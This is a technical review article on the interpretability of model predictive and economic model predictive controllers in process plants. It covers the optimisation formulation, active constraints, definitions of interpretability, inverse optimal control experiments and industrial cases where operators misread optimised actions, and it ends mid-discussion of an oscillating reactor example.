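# Interpretability of controllers that choose actions by solving optimisation problems

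## How does a controller choose an action by solving an optimisation problem?

An optimisation-based controller computes each action by solving an optimisation problem at that moment. The designer supplies a model of the controlled system, an objective function and a set of limits, rather than a rule for each situation, and a computer repeatedly works out the action from these while the system runs. The main kind is model predictive control (MPC), which is common in oil refineries and petrochemical plants and has spread to buildings and greenhouses. The interpretability of such a controller is, loosely, the extent to which the people around it can understand why it took an action and judge whether the action was sound. People often lack this understanding even though engineers can write down every equation in the controller.

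Lee and Markus described the basic procedure in a 1967 book on optimal control, according to *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017). Groups at Shell Oil and the French firm ADERSA independently built the first industrial systems in the 1970s. A survey counted more than 4,500 applications worldwide by the end of 1999, according to the chapter on MPC in *Process Dynamics and Control* (Seborg and colleagues, 2011). Early controllers acted once every several minutes and needed a specialised computer. Today the interval is milliseconds, on cheap embedded hardware, according to lecture notes from the Swedish university KTH (2025).

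### From single loops to a joint calculation

Industrial control is usually built from single feedback loops. Each loop connects one output, a quantity the controller is meant to influence, to one input, a quantity the controller sets. A sensor measures the output, and a fixed rule changes the input based on the gap between the measurement and the desired value (the set point). In the usual rule, PID, the correction depends on the present gap, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Anyone who can see the set point and the measurement can usually tell whether the input should go up or down.

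Loops of this kind perform poorly when one input affects several outputs, or when an input reaches its limit. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a paper machine. The inputs are the steam pressures in two dryer sections, and the outputs are the moisture of the sheet at the size press and, later, at the reel. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. With two separate loops, the first brings the size-press moisture back to its set point, but the second reaches its maximum steam pressure and leaves the reel moisture off target. Under the same pressure limit, an MPC controller lets the size-press moisture fall below its set point to bring the reel moisture closer to its target.

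To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the sheet is 2 points too wet at the size press and 3 points too wet at the reel. Each unit of extra steam in the first section removes 1 point at the press and half a point at the reel. Each unit in the second section removes 1 point at the reel only, and only 1 unit is available. The separate loops apply 2 units in the first section and 1 in the second, which puts the press exactly on target and leaves the reel 1 point too wet. A controller that minimises the sum of the squared errors applies 2.4 units and 1 unit, which leaves the press 0.4 points too dry and the reel 0.8 points too wet. This reduces the sum from 1 to 0.8, but someone who watches only the first section sees the controller overshoot a press target it could have met exactly.

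### One cycle of MPC

MPC repeats the same cycle at every sampling instant. The controller first reads the current values of the outputs, the inputs and any disturbances that have sensors. It then compares the latest measurement with the model's prediction for that moment. In the common scheme that Seborg and colleagues describe, the controller adds the difference to all its predictions of the future. This feedback corrects for an imperfect model.

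Before it optimises, an industrial controller also checks which variables are available, since a sensor may be out for recalibration or an operator may have taken a valve into manual control. It also checks for inputs whose effects are so similar that only very large movements could control the outputs independently. It then searches for the sequence of future inputs that gives the lowest total cost over the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead it predicts, while staying within the limits. It sends the first action of that sequence to the plant, usually as a set point for a lower-level PID loop, and discards the rest. At the next sampling instant, it starts again from new measurements.

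An MPC controller computes a long plan but uses only its first step because, as Seborg and colleagues explain, carrying out the whole plan would mean ignoring every measurement that arrived in the meantime. The later steps still matter because they determine what the first step should be. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) illustrates this with a greenhouse that must stay below 25°C. The temperature is now 22°C, but sunshine is forecast, and the model predicts 28°C three steps ahead if nothing changes. An MPC controller starts cooling at once, whereas a purely reactive controller would wait until the temperature passed 25°C.

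### The problem written out

The general problem, in a form close to the one Naagarajan and colleagues use, is to choose the inputs $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ so as to

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + \ell_T(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x_{\text{meas}}, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k), \qquad g(x_k, u_k, d_k) \le 0, \qquad g_T(x_N) \le 0.$$

The index $k$ counts steps into the future, and $N$ is the prediction horizon. The state $x_k$ collects the quantities that, together with the inputs and disturbances, determine how the plant will develop; in a chemical reactor these might be the temperature and the concentrations. The input $u_k$ is what the controller sets at step $k$, and $d_k$ is the forecast of outside disturbances such as sunshine. The stage cost $\ell$ assigns a cost to each step, and $\ell_T$ assigns one to the final state. The first of the four conditions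 starts the prediction from the measured state. The second is the model, which gives the next state from the present one. The third limits the inputs and states along the way, and the fourth limits the final state.

If the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and there are no inequality limits, the best inputs are a fixed matrix multiplied by the predicted errors. Engineers can compute that matrix in advance, and the controller is then a fixed rule much like a large PID loop. When the problem includes inequality limits, a numerical solver has to find the best inputs at each step instead.

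Limits on inputs are normally hard constraints, which the controller cannot violate, because a valve, for example, cannot open beyond fully open. Limits on outputs are usually soft, meaning the controller may exceed them at a penalty, since a large disturbance could otherwise leave the problem with no solution. Many outputs have limits but no set point. The level in a surge tank, for instance, can drift anywhere between its bounds, and the controller uses that freedom to serve other aims.

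### Active constraints

An active constraint is a limit that the optimal solution reaches. In the paper example, the steam limit of the second dryer section is active, which explains the odd behaviour of the first section. If 2 units of steam had been available in the second section, the controller would have applied exactly 2 in the first and put both moistures on target. Each constraint also has a multiplier, or shadow price, which is the rate at which the optimal cost falls as the constraint is relaxed. The steam limit's multiplier here is 1.6, so a small increase in the available steam lowers the cost by about 1.6 times that increase. A limit that the solution does not reach has a multiplier of zero.

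The limit that affects the current action may become active only later in the plan. In the greenhouse, cooling starts when no temperature limit binds yet, because one binds some steps later. The set of active constraints can also change with disturbances, equipment availability and process conditions, often enough that industrial controllers recalculate their set points as frequently as every minute. Bernardino and Skogestad (2022) point out that standard MPC, which holds a chosen set of variables at constant set points, does not handle such changes optimally, and they propose switching the controlled variables whenever the active constraints change.

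For a linear model with a quadratic cost, the controller follows a linear rule that changes when the set of active constraints changes. A supervisor who has learned how the controller responds to a disturbance under one set of active constraints can therefore see a different response to the same disturbance under another.

### Tracking a set point and pursuing profit

In tracking MPC, the cost measures distance from a target. The standard industrial arrangement has two layers. The first calculates the most profitable steady state, a condition in which nothing changes over time, and the MPC controller then steers the plant to that state and holds it there. A typical stage cost is a weighted sum of the squared deviations of states and inputs from their steady-state values.

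Economic MPC (EMPC) removes the division by putting the economic quantity directly into the stage cost. The controller then optimises profit or yield at every step and need not hold the plant at a steady state. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example of such a cost, the energy used in each sampling interval multiplied by the price of energy. Only the cost differs from tracking MPC, but the behaviour can differ a great deal. Rawlings and colleagues compare a tracking controller and an economic controller on a linear system with two states and one input. Both start at the same point and end at the same optimal steady state. The tracking controller goes there directly, while the economic controller takes a detour because the states along the way have a lower economic cost.

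With some plants an economic controller never settles. A short argument shows why it can afford not to. Let $x_s$ be a steady state, $u_s$ the input that holds it, and require every plan to end at $x_s$. After the controller has applied the first action $u$ of a plan, one available plan for the next step is to follow the rest of the old one and then stay at $x_s$ for one step more. The new optimum can cost no more than that, so the optimal cost $V$ satisfies

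$$V(x^{+}) \le V(x) - \ell(x,u) + \ell(x_s,u_s),$$

where $x^{+}$ is the next state. Adding this inequality over many steps and dividing by their number shows that the long-run average cost is no higher than the cost of sitting at the steady state, provided the model is exact and costs have a lower bound. The result puts a ceiling on the average cost and places no requirement on the path. For many nonlinear systems an oscillation is cheaper on average than any steady state, and Rawlings and colleagues expect an optimising controller to push such a plant away from a steady state even where that state is stable. They also prove that the plant does converge under a condition called strict dissipativity, which in effect rules out any gain from staying in motion.

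*Responsive Economic Model Predictive Control for Next-Generation Manufacturing* (Durand, 2020) gives an example of an economic problem for a reactor that makes ethylene oxide. The controller adjusts the feed flow rate and the concentration of ethylene in the feed to maximise the rate at which ethylene oxide leaves the reactor. A constraint fixes the total amount of ethylene fed over each operating period, so the controller decides when to feed it. The problem includes no set point for temperature or concentration.

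### Keeping an economic controller within safe bounds

Optimising an economic cost directly can make a plant unstable. Lyapunov-based EMPC, the version at the centre of Durand's work, addresses this by adding constraints based on a second, simpler controller. Engineers must already have this controller, $h(x)$, which is an explicit rule known to return the plant to a steady state from anywhere within a certain region. They must also have a Lyapunov function $V(x)$ (a different $V$ from the optimal cost above), which is zero at the steady state, positive elsewhere, and decreases over time while $h$ controls the plant. Its value is somewhat like height in a bowl. The stability region is the set of states where $V(x) \le \rho$ for some number $\rho$.

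Inside this region the designer marks out a smaller one, $V(x) \le \rho_e$. While the measured state lies in the smaller region, the controller may pursue profit in any way it can, as long as the predicted state stays there over the whole horizon. If a disturbance carries the state out of the smaller region, another constraint takes over:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x,u) \le \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x,h(x)).$$

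Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, and the inequality requires the chosen action to reduce $V$ at least as fast as the simple controller would. The gap between the two regions is a margin for disturbances and the time between measurements. If the disturbances and the sampling period are small enough, the state never leaves the stability region, and the problem always has a solution because the actions of $h$ satisfy the constraints. The designer can also choose a time after which the second constraint always applies, which drives the plant towards the steady state.

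These guarantees limit where the plant can go, but they barely restrict how it moves within the smaller region. A person watching the trends on a screen could see large and continual movement that is consistent with the guarantees.

### The operator

The operator supervises the plant and can switch the controller off. Forbes and colleagues call operators the true end-users of MPC, and note that it may automate tasks operators used to handle. Operators can also take back part of the control by putting one loop into manual. The controller then re-optimises without that input, and the remaining inputs may move in unexpected ways. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*, O'Connor and Gopaluni observe that the engineers and operators who keep these systems running often have to interpret the optimiser's solution to understand what the controller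 did.

With a tracking controller, the operator can compare the plant with the set point on the screen, and a plant that moves away from it and stays away deserves attention. An economic controller may offer no such reference, so a profitable swing in temperature can look the same as the start of a fault. Durand argues that operators and engineers need to be sure at all times that the plant is safe, and that if they cannot tell whether it is in an upset condition, they will probably disable the features that make the controller hard to understand. Durand concludes that interpretability will be a major factor in whether industry adopts EMPC.

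The argument is plausible, but Durand presented it as already recognised and cited no survey or plant record for it. Direct experience with EMPC was scarce. Five years earlier, Forbes and colleagues had found few reported applications, and their warning that operators may turn off a controller they do not understand was about conventional MPC. Later in 2020, Durand and Messina asked in *Interpretability for Moving Toward Verification of Advanced and Data-Driven Control* what interpretability could mean for a controller that computes non-intuitive actions to optimise profit. They wanted operators to be able to assess whether the controller's actions are appropriate, including when its model changes over time.

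## What would it mean for such a controller to be interpretable?

An operator who has read all of an MPC controller's cost function, model and limits may still be unable to say why the steam pressure rose a minute ago. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of ways to explain machine-learning systems, distinguishes between how complete an explanation is and how interpretable it is. In its terms, an explanation is complete to the extent that it describes a system accurately and lets people anticipate its behaviour in more situations, and interpretable to the extent that people can understand it with the knowledge and vocabulary they have. Revealing every operation and parameter of a computer program gives a perfectly complete explanation, but it may be of no use to the person who asked. The written-out MPC problem, together with its solver's code, is complete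 in this sense.

### The problem, the control law and the action

"Understanding the controller" can mean understanding the optimisation problem that the designer wrote, the control law that follows from it, or the action the controller has just taken.

The optimisation problem is usually the easiest of these to read, but predicting what the controller will do requires solving it.

The control law is the map from the state of the plant to the action. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) goes as far as to define a controller as such a map. The paper machine from earlier is small enough to write its law out. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the points by which the sheet is too wet at the press and at the reel before any correction, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the extra steam in the two dryer sections. With the same invented numbers, and no limit except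 the 1 unit available in the second section, the law is

$$(u_1, u_2) = \begin{cases} (e_1,\; e_2 - 0.5\,e_1) & \text{if } e_2 - 0.5\,e_1 \le 1, \\ (0.8\,e_1 + 0.4\,e_2 - 0.4,\; 1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the first case, the steam in the first section depends only on the moisture at the press. In the second case, each additional point of moisture at the reel adds 0.4 units of steam in the first section. The factor of 0.4 does not appear in the problem the designer wrote.

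For any linear model with a quadratic cost and linear limits, the law has this form. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, write it as

$$u = K_i x + g_i \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ lies in region } \mathcal{R}_i,$$

where each region is a flat-sided piece of the state space with its own matrix $K_i$ and offset $g_i$. Each region belongs to a set of active constraints, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the prediction horizon, as Mihai, Stoican and colleagues explain in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025). To see where the growth comes from, take one input with an upper and a lower limit and a horizon of 10 steps. At each step the planned input can sit on the upper limit, on the lower limit or between them, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$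 combinations, although many of them never occur. The designer's choices affect the count in ways that are hard to foresee. Jones and Zeilinger, in *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, show a problem with two states and one input whose law has 11, 39 or 315 regions, depending only on the weight that the cost gives to the input.

A single action is the value of the control law at one moment. An operator could look it up in the table of regions and learn that the controller applies 2.4 units of steam in the first section, but not why. The controller chose that amount because the second section has run out of steam and the cost function weights errors at the reel and the press equally. Both reasons come from the optimisation problem, so a useful explanation of one action draws on the problem, but only on the few parts that affected that action.

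Researchers in optimisation and control have tried to make different things interpretable, and have not always said which. Some try to make the whole control law interpretable. In *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) observe that people may reject optimised solutions because the software can produce a completely different solution when circumstances change. They propose optimising a small decision tree that states which solution applies when. In *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, Mitrai (2025) fits a tree with short formulas at its ends to imitate an MPC controller for a reactor. The tree controlled the reactor about as well as the original controller. Naagarajan and colleagues instead try to explain individual control moves. Success with one of these does not guarantee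 success with the other, since an operator may have a readable tree for the whole law and still not know what purpose a particular branch serves.

### Durand and Messina's programme

In 2020, Durand and Messina asked what interpretability could mean for EMPC. Durand's group had already designed an EMPC that could use learning to adjust some of its constraints, within a range where theory guarantees that the adjustments cannot destabilise the plant. Durand and Messina expected that confining adaptation to such a range would often be impractical. They argued that people need some other basis for trusting the controller when guarantees are unavailable, and that interpretability might provide it.

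They planned first to define cases in which the actions of an EMPC are not interpretable, and then to define interpretability mathematically in several ways. They gave two examples, one based on recognising patterns and the other on the directions in which the process moves when the inputs move in certain directions. They would then analyse how to change the EMPC formulation to make the controller more interpretable under each definition. The last part of the plan concerned controllers whose neural-network model changes over time.

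The plan treats interpretability as something a designer could measure and build in, as designers already do with stability. That is more ambitious than adding an explanation to a finished controller. Both examples also concern how the plant and its inputs behave over time, so they are closer to the control law than to the optimisation problem or the reasons for one action. An operator could recognise a daily rise and fall in temperature without knowing what it achieves.

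Durand and Messina published this programme as a conference abstract with no formulas, worked cases or results, and no full paper appears to have followed. Two years later, the same group discussed interpretability again in a talk, *Data-Gathering Lyapunov-Based Economic Model Predictive Control* (2022), about telling physically meaningful process models from others. The group had changed a parameter of a reactor and retrained a neural-network model of it to see how the network's weights changed. It concluded that interpretability would need a more rigorous and systematic definition to be useful for building such models automatically. That conclusion concerns the model rather than the controller, but it suggests that the group did not yet have a general definition it was satisfied with.

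### General definitions applied to MPC

Machine learning has more developed definitions of interpretability, though they were written for other systems. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that researchers use "interpretability" for several distinct ideas. It separates transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which means getting useful information about a model's decisions without necessarily learning how it works. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the algorithm that trains it.

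Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability, meaning that a person should be able to take the input data and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. An MPC controller in its usual form fails this test, since nobody can solve a problem with dozens of variables by hand between two sampling instants. Lipton adds that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work needed to compute a single output. These can differ widely in MPC, where the optimisation problem is short to write but laborious to solve. The table of regions may be too large to store, let alone read, but using it takes little work. Karg and Lucia describe search trees that find the right region in a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of regions, after which computing the action takes one matrix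 multiplication and one matrix addition. A nonlinear economic controller generally has no exact table of this kind.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Much of an MPC problem meets this requirement. An engineer can readily understand a heat-transfer coefficient, a maximum valve opening or an electricity price. The solver's intermediate steps usually do not meet it, and the weights in a tracking cost may not either. An engineer can describe a weight of 0.3 as the penalty on a squared temperature error, but its effect depends on the other weights, the units and the horizon. Lipton makes a similar point about linear models, whose coefficients look intuitive but can change sign when someone adds or removes another variable.

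Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produces the model. Lipton notes that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. The closest counterpart in MPC is the solver. A problem with a linear model, linear limits and a suitable quadratic cost has exactly one best plan, and standard solvers reliably find it. A nonlinear economic problem may have several locally best plans, and which one the solver returns can depend on where its search began. Linear MPC is almost perfectly transparent in this sense, yet its operators remain puzzled, so algorithmic transparency cannot be what they lack.

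Lipton's account of why people ask for interpretability may be more useful than any of these tests. Lipton thinks they do so when the formal objective differs from what matters in practice. If an EMPC problem included everything the plant's staff cared about, they would need to trust only the model and the solver. Durand suggests that it may not, because the most profitable inputs may wear out valves faster than the company would like, and such considerations can be hard or costly to include. The operator then has to judge the action against concerns that the problem leaves out.

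### Prediction, explanation and verification

Predictability is one of several properties that are easy to confuse with interpretability. Durand notes that the behaviour of a plant under EMPC may be hard to predict without simulating the plant and controller together. An engineer who runs such simulations with a good model can predict the next action very well, but may understand it no better than before. Conversely, a greenhouse operator who did not expect the cooling to start at 22°C may understand it immediately on hearing that sunshine is forecast.

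That remark about the forecast is an after-the-fact explanation. It can be correct and helpful even if the operator still cannot predict what the controller will do tomorrow. Gilpin and colleagues warn that people tend to prefer simple explanations, so a researcher who judges explanations by how well people like them may end up with ones that are merely persuasive. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. In a control room, a plausible account of a faulty action could delay the operator in switching the controller off.

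Verification, as Durand uses the term, means certifying that a controller will perform in practice as intended. It does not require anyone to understand individual actions. The guarantees of Lyapunov-based EMPC, for instance, hold whether or not the operator can follow the plant's movements. Understanding an action does not verify the controller either. An operator may see that the greenhouse is cooling because of the forecast, but the forecast may be wrong. Durand and Messina nevertheless connected understanding with verification, since they wanted operators to be able to assess whether an action is appropriate. This is a stricter standard for interpretability than familiarity, because the operator must understand an action well enough to recognise when it is bad.

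By this standard, EMPC that tracks a steady state is only slightly interpretable, though it is the one kind of EMPC that Durand credits with "a form of interpretability". Engineers and operators understand its reference behaviour, as Durand notes, but they may still be unable to explain its individual moves.

### An explanation as a simplified model and a function

The most formal proposal for controllers is in *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (Porcari, Materassi and Formentin, 2025). It covers controllers whose inner workings are unknown, such as those learned from data, and builds an explanation in two steps. The analyst first replaces the system with a simplified model from a class that people find easy to interpret, then applies an "interpretability function", which turns the model's parameters into the quantities that serve as the explanation.

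Porcari and colleagues point out that familiar methods already have this structure. LIME, a common way to explain one output of a machine-learning model, fits a linear regression to the model's behaviour near that output, and its interpretability function returns the coefficients unchanged. SHAP, also common, averages each variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables could enter. The scheme makes explicit two choices that researchers often leave implicit, the simplified model and the function of its parameters, so that people can criticise them separately. But it includes no test of which choices produce understanding, so any simplified model and any function of its parameters would fit the definition, including ones that no operator could use.

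Porcari and colleagues choose linear models for feedback controllers. The coefficients of the linearised controller could serve as the explanation, as could its poles and zeros, which describe how fast and how stably it responds. The researchers prefer inverse optimal control, which starts from observed actions and looks for a cost that would make them optimal. The weights in that cost express how the controller trades errors against control effort.

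The procedure starts with recordings of the plant under the controller, all near one operating point. If no linear model is available, the analyst estimates one from the same data:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k).$$

The analyst then assumes that the controller behaves like a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left( x(k)^\top Q\, x(k) + u(k)^\top R\, u(k) \right)$$

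without any limits on states or inputs. The matrix $Q$ contains the weights on errors in the state, and $R$ the weights on control effort. For given $Q$ and $R$, the best inputs satisfy three conditions:

$$\lambda(k) = A^\top \lambda(k+1) + Q\,x(k), \qquad \lambda(N) = 0, \qquad u(k) = -R^{-1} B^\top \lambda(k+1).$$

The vector $\lambda(k)$ is half the rate at which the remaining cost rises with each component of the state at step $k$. The first condition gives $\lambda(k)$ by working backwards from the end, where no cost remains. The last condition sets each input at the point where a little more effort would add as much to the cost now as it would remove later. Together with the plant model, the conditions determine the path of the state from its starting point. The analyst searches for the $Q$ and $R$ whose paths have the smallest squared distance from the recorded ones, averaged over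 all recordings, and uses these matrices as the explanation.

### Two experiments with known weights

Porcari and colleagues tested the method in simulation on MPC controllers they had tuned themselves, so they could compare the inferred weights with the true ones. The first plant was linear, with two states and two inputs. For each of two prediction horizons, they recorded 30 runs of 30 steps from random starting points, with slight measurement noise. The weights in the controller's cost function were the same throughout.

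| | Weight on first state | Weight on second state | Coupling term | Weights on the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True MPC cost | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Inferred, horizon of 10 steps | 0.265 | 0.112 | 0.015 | 0.988 and 1.012 |
| Inferred, horizon of 5 steps | 0.014 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 1.06 and 0.949 |

The method inferred weights close to the true ones with the longer horizon, but with the shorter horizon the weight on the first state fell to about a twentieth of its true value, and the second state became more important than the first. Porcari and colleagues interpreted the small weights as a sign of a less aggressive controller. They also checked that an LQR with the inferred weights followed the recorded paths more closely than an LQR with the true weights.

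The change probably arises because a controller with a 5-step horizon leaves out any error that persists beyond it, while the LQR in the fit includes errors over all 30 steps. To reproduce the same mild actions, the fit has to give each error a smaller weight. The inferred weights therefore summarise how the controller behaves, including the effect of its horizon. This could be useful to a designer who believed that the first state had priority. But the inferred weights are a poor guide to what the controller is minimising, because its cost function still contains the weights 0.3 and 0.1. Someone who relied on the explanation might try to fix the sluggishness by raising the weights, when the cause was the horizon.

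In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018) simulated a controller that planned over an infinite horizon. Two inverse methods that assumed a finite horizon failed to recover the controller's weights, even from long recordings.

The second plant in Porcari and colleagues' tests was an inverted pendulum, which is nonlinear. Its MPC controller had a horizon of 5 steps and weights of 1,000 on the angle, 100 on the angular speed and 1 on the input. Porcari and colleagues explained its behaviour near two positions, upright and horizontal, with the input weight fixed at 1:

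$$\hat{Q}_{\text{upright}} = \begin{bmatrix} 11.7 & 18.2 \\ 18.2 & 28.3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{Q}_{\text{horizontal}} = \begin{bmatrix} 12.9 & 12.4 \\ 12.4 & 19.2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Neither matrix resembles the true weights. The true cost weights the angle ten times as heavily as the speed, whereas both explanations weight the speed more heavily than the angle. The upright matrix is almost exactly singular, so the inferred cost penalises essentially one combination of angle $\theta$ and speed $\omega$, roughly $(3.4\,\theta + 5.3\,\omega)^2$. Under this penalty, a tilted pendulum returning at the right speed would incur no state cost.

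Porcari and colleagues conclude that the controller penalises the input less when the pendulum is upright, which they find physically sensible because holding a pendulum horizontal takes a larger input. The evidence for this reading is mixed. Two of the three distinct entries are larger for the upright position, but the weight on the angle is slightly smaller. The true cost also penalises only departures from the input that holds the pendulum in place, not the holding input itself. The difference may instead come from the plant, because gravity pulls a nearly upright pendulum further over as it tilts, while near the horizontal its pull hardly changes with the angle.

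The controller's cost, which Porcari and colleagues wrote themselves, does not couple angle and speed. They also take the large off-diagonal terms as a sign that it does, which is wrong if taken literally. The coupled matrix is better understood as the LQR cost that best imitates a short-horizon controller. When they allowed only diagonal matrices, the upright weights became 63.9 for the angle and 49.0 for the speed, which reversed their order. They prefer the coupled version because it followed the recorded paths more closely.

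### Different weights, the same behaviour

This sensitivity to assumptions reflects a general difficulty with inferring costs. Multiplying $Q$ and $R$ by the same number leaves the best actions unchanged, which is why Porcari and colleagues fixed the input weight for the pendulum. When a plant has fewer inputs than states, as the pendulum does, the weights can also vary in other ways without changing the best actions. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) describes how this happens in continuous time. One can add the rate of change of some function of the state to the running cost and adjust the final cost to match. Over the whole run, these additions sum to an amount that depends only on the starting state, which the controller cannot influence, so the optimal actions stay the same even though the weights have changed.

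Additional assumptions can remove this freedom. Porcari and colleagues set the weight on the final state to zero, and they cite earlier work showing that $Q$ is then unique. But the analyst chooses that assumption, and nothing in the recordings supports it. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, show that for a regulator that minimises its average cost over time, identifying the cost is in general ill-posed, although one can still recover the feedback rule reliably from data. This is awkward for interpretability because the cost, which would tell an operator about the controller's priorities, may depend on a convention even when the data determine the feedback rule.

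### Can inferred weights explain an action at a limit?

Neither of the MPC controllers that Porcari and colleagues tested had constraints, so their results don't show whether the method works when a constraint determines the controller's action. This happens often in process plants, and these are the actions that most need explaining there.

The paper machine shows what can go wrong. The controller there applies 2.4 units of steam in the first section and 1 in the second, because the second section has no more to give. Suppose an analyst who does not know about the limit looks for a cost that makes this action optimal. One cost that fits exactly is

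$$(\text{press error})^2 + (\text{reel error})^2 + 0.8\,u_2^2.$$

According to this explanation, the controller holds back steam in the second section to save effort. But the true cost doesn't penalise steam, and the controller uses all the steam available there. At the observed action, the inferred penalty rises at a rate of 1.6 per unit of steam, which equals the multiplier of the hidden limit. The explanation also predicts badly when the sheet is 1 point too wet at each place. The limit then no longer restricts the controller, which applies 1 unit and 0.5 units of steam and removes both errors. The inferred cost predicts 1.1 and 0.25 units, which would leave errors at both places.

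Menner and colleagues demonstrated the same failure, and a remedy, on a simulated pendulum whose motor could deliver at most 5 newton-metres of torque. A method that assumed no constraints inferred the wrong weights from stretches of data in which the motor reached that limit, but came very close to the true weights from later stretches in which it did not. Their own method treats the largest and smallest torques in the data as possible limits and infers a multiplier for each together with the weights. A positive multiplier indicates a real constraint. This method recovered the weights from every stretch and correctly identified the upper limit whenever it was active. It could not identify the lower limit, which the motor never reached.

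In some situations, no method can infer the weights in a controller's cost from its action. When a controller has two inputs and two independent constraints are active, the constraints alone determine the action, so it carries no information about the weights. *Feasible Region-based Identification Using Duality (Extended Version)* (2020) shows this for a controller that avoids obstacles. Explaining such an action by the controller's priorities would be a mistake even if the analyst knew those priorities exactly.

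Methods that allow for constraints were slow to arrive. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) found that few existing methods applied directly when input limits were active in the recordings, and called the problem largely unresolved. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) infers the limits, rather than the cost, from expert behaviour. This is seldom necessary for an operator's MPC controller, because its limits are on file and its solver can report which of them were active. Inferring a cost is more useful for a controller trained from data, or for checking whether a short horizon has changed the priorities that a designer thought the weights expressed.

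## When do optimised actions resist human understanding?

Durand and Messina planned to begin with a list of uninterpretable cases but did not publish it. Work on industrial MPC, EMPC theory and robot planning, however, describes at least eight circumstances in which people are likely to misread an optimised action, and these need different remedies. Sometimes the operator lacks a fact, such as a forecast, and would understand the action once told. Sometimes the operator has the facts but would need a calculation that nobody can do in their head. Sometimes there is hardly any reason for the choice, because the solver returned one of several plans that were about equally good. Many of these actions are correct, but some are faults, and the two can look the same on a screen.

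### Facts the operator does not have

The simplest case is the greenhouse of Naagarajan and colleagues, where the controller starts cooling at 22°C because sunshine is forecast. An operator used to thermostats expects cooling to start near the 25°C limit, so the early cooling looks like wasted energy.

The forecast explains why the controller cools at all, but not why it starts now. It usually starts now because the equipment has limited power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts 24, 26 and 28°C over the next three steps without cooling, and that each step of full cooling lowers every later temperature by 1 degree. Full cooling from now on gives 23, 24 and 25°C, which just meets the 25°C limit. If the controller waited one step, the temperature would reach 26°C at the third step even with full cooling from then on. If it waited until the temperature passed 25°C, the temperature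 would reach 27°C.

Looking at the day's trends afterwards does not help the operator, because the early cooling kept the temperature from exceeding 25°C and the violation that justified it exists only in the controller's prediction. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted values, which would probably be enough here. Such a display would also help when the action is a mistake. If the forecast is for sunshine but the sky is overcast, an operator who can see the forecast can tell that the controller is working correctly from bad information.

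A controller's action can also be hard to understand when the reason for it lies elsewhere in the plant. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) describes an operator who runs an upstream process while the controller accounts for a few downstream variables. The operator judges each move by its effect on the upstream process and may conclude that the controller is malfunctioning. If the operator then switches to manual control, the plant moves away from its optimum and the operator's workload increases.

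Elnawawi, Siang, O'Connor and Gopaluni, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*, analyse a real incident of this kind at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia. The controller there handles 108 variables and runs a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. It normally pushes the feed rate to its upper limit, but one day it cut the feed sharply. The cause was in a downstream column that removes ethane. For several hours the controller had been raising the steam to that column's reboiler to keep the ethane content of the bottom product and a tray temperature within their limits. The extra steam eventually made the pressure drop across the column surge, and the controller cut the feed to relieve it. Plant engineers thought the original cause was probably a lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane.

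The feed cut was a reasonable response to a real problem. An operator who mistook it for a malfunction and restored the feed would have put more load on a column that was already at its limit. The control system contained all the relevant facts, but they were scattered among more than a hundred variables, each with a measurement, a target and two limits. In this case the operator needs someone, or some software, to pick out the three or four trends that matter.

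### Oscillation at an invisible boundary

To understand the actions of Lyapunov-based EMPC, an operator also needs to know where the plant is relative to the region in which the controller may optimise for profit, and ordinary control-room trends do not show this. Durand simulated a stirred-tank reactor in which reactant A turns into product B and gives off heat. Every 36 seconds, the controller set the concentration of A in the feed and the rate of heating or cooling to maximise production. The stability region was $V(x) \le 300$, and the controller could optimise for profit within the smaller region $V(x) \le 225$.

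The reactor's temperature and concentration oscillated, as did the inputs, although an operator would expect them to settle. The most profitable place to run this reactor is exactly on the boundary of the smaller region, and with a perfect model the controller could hold it there. Durand's controller used the right equations but solved them with a time step ten times as long as the simulated plant's. The small resulting error carried the state just outside the boundary when the controller had predicted that it would stay inside. Outside, the other constraint took effect and forced $V$ down at least as fast as the simple backup controller would have. Once the state was back inside, the controller steered it towards the boundary again.

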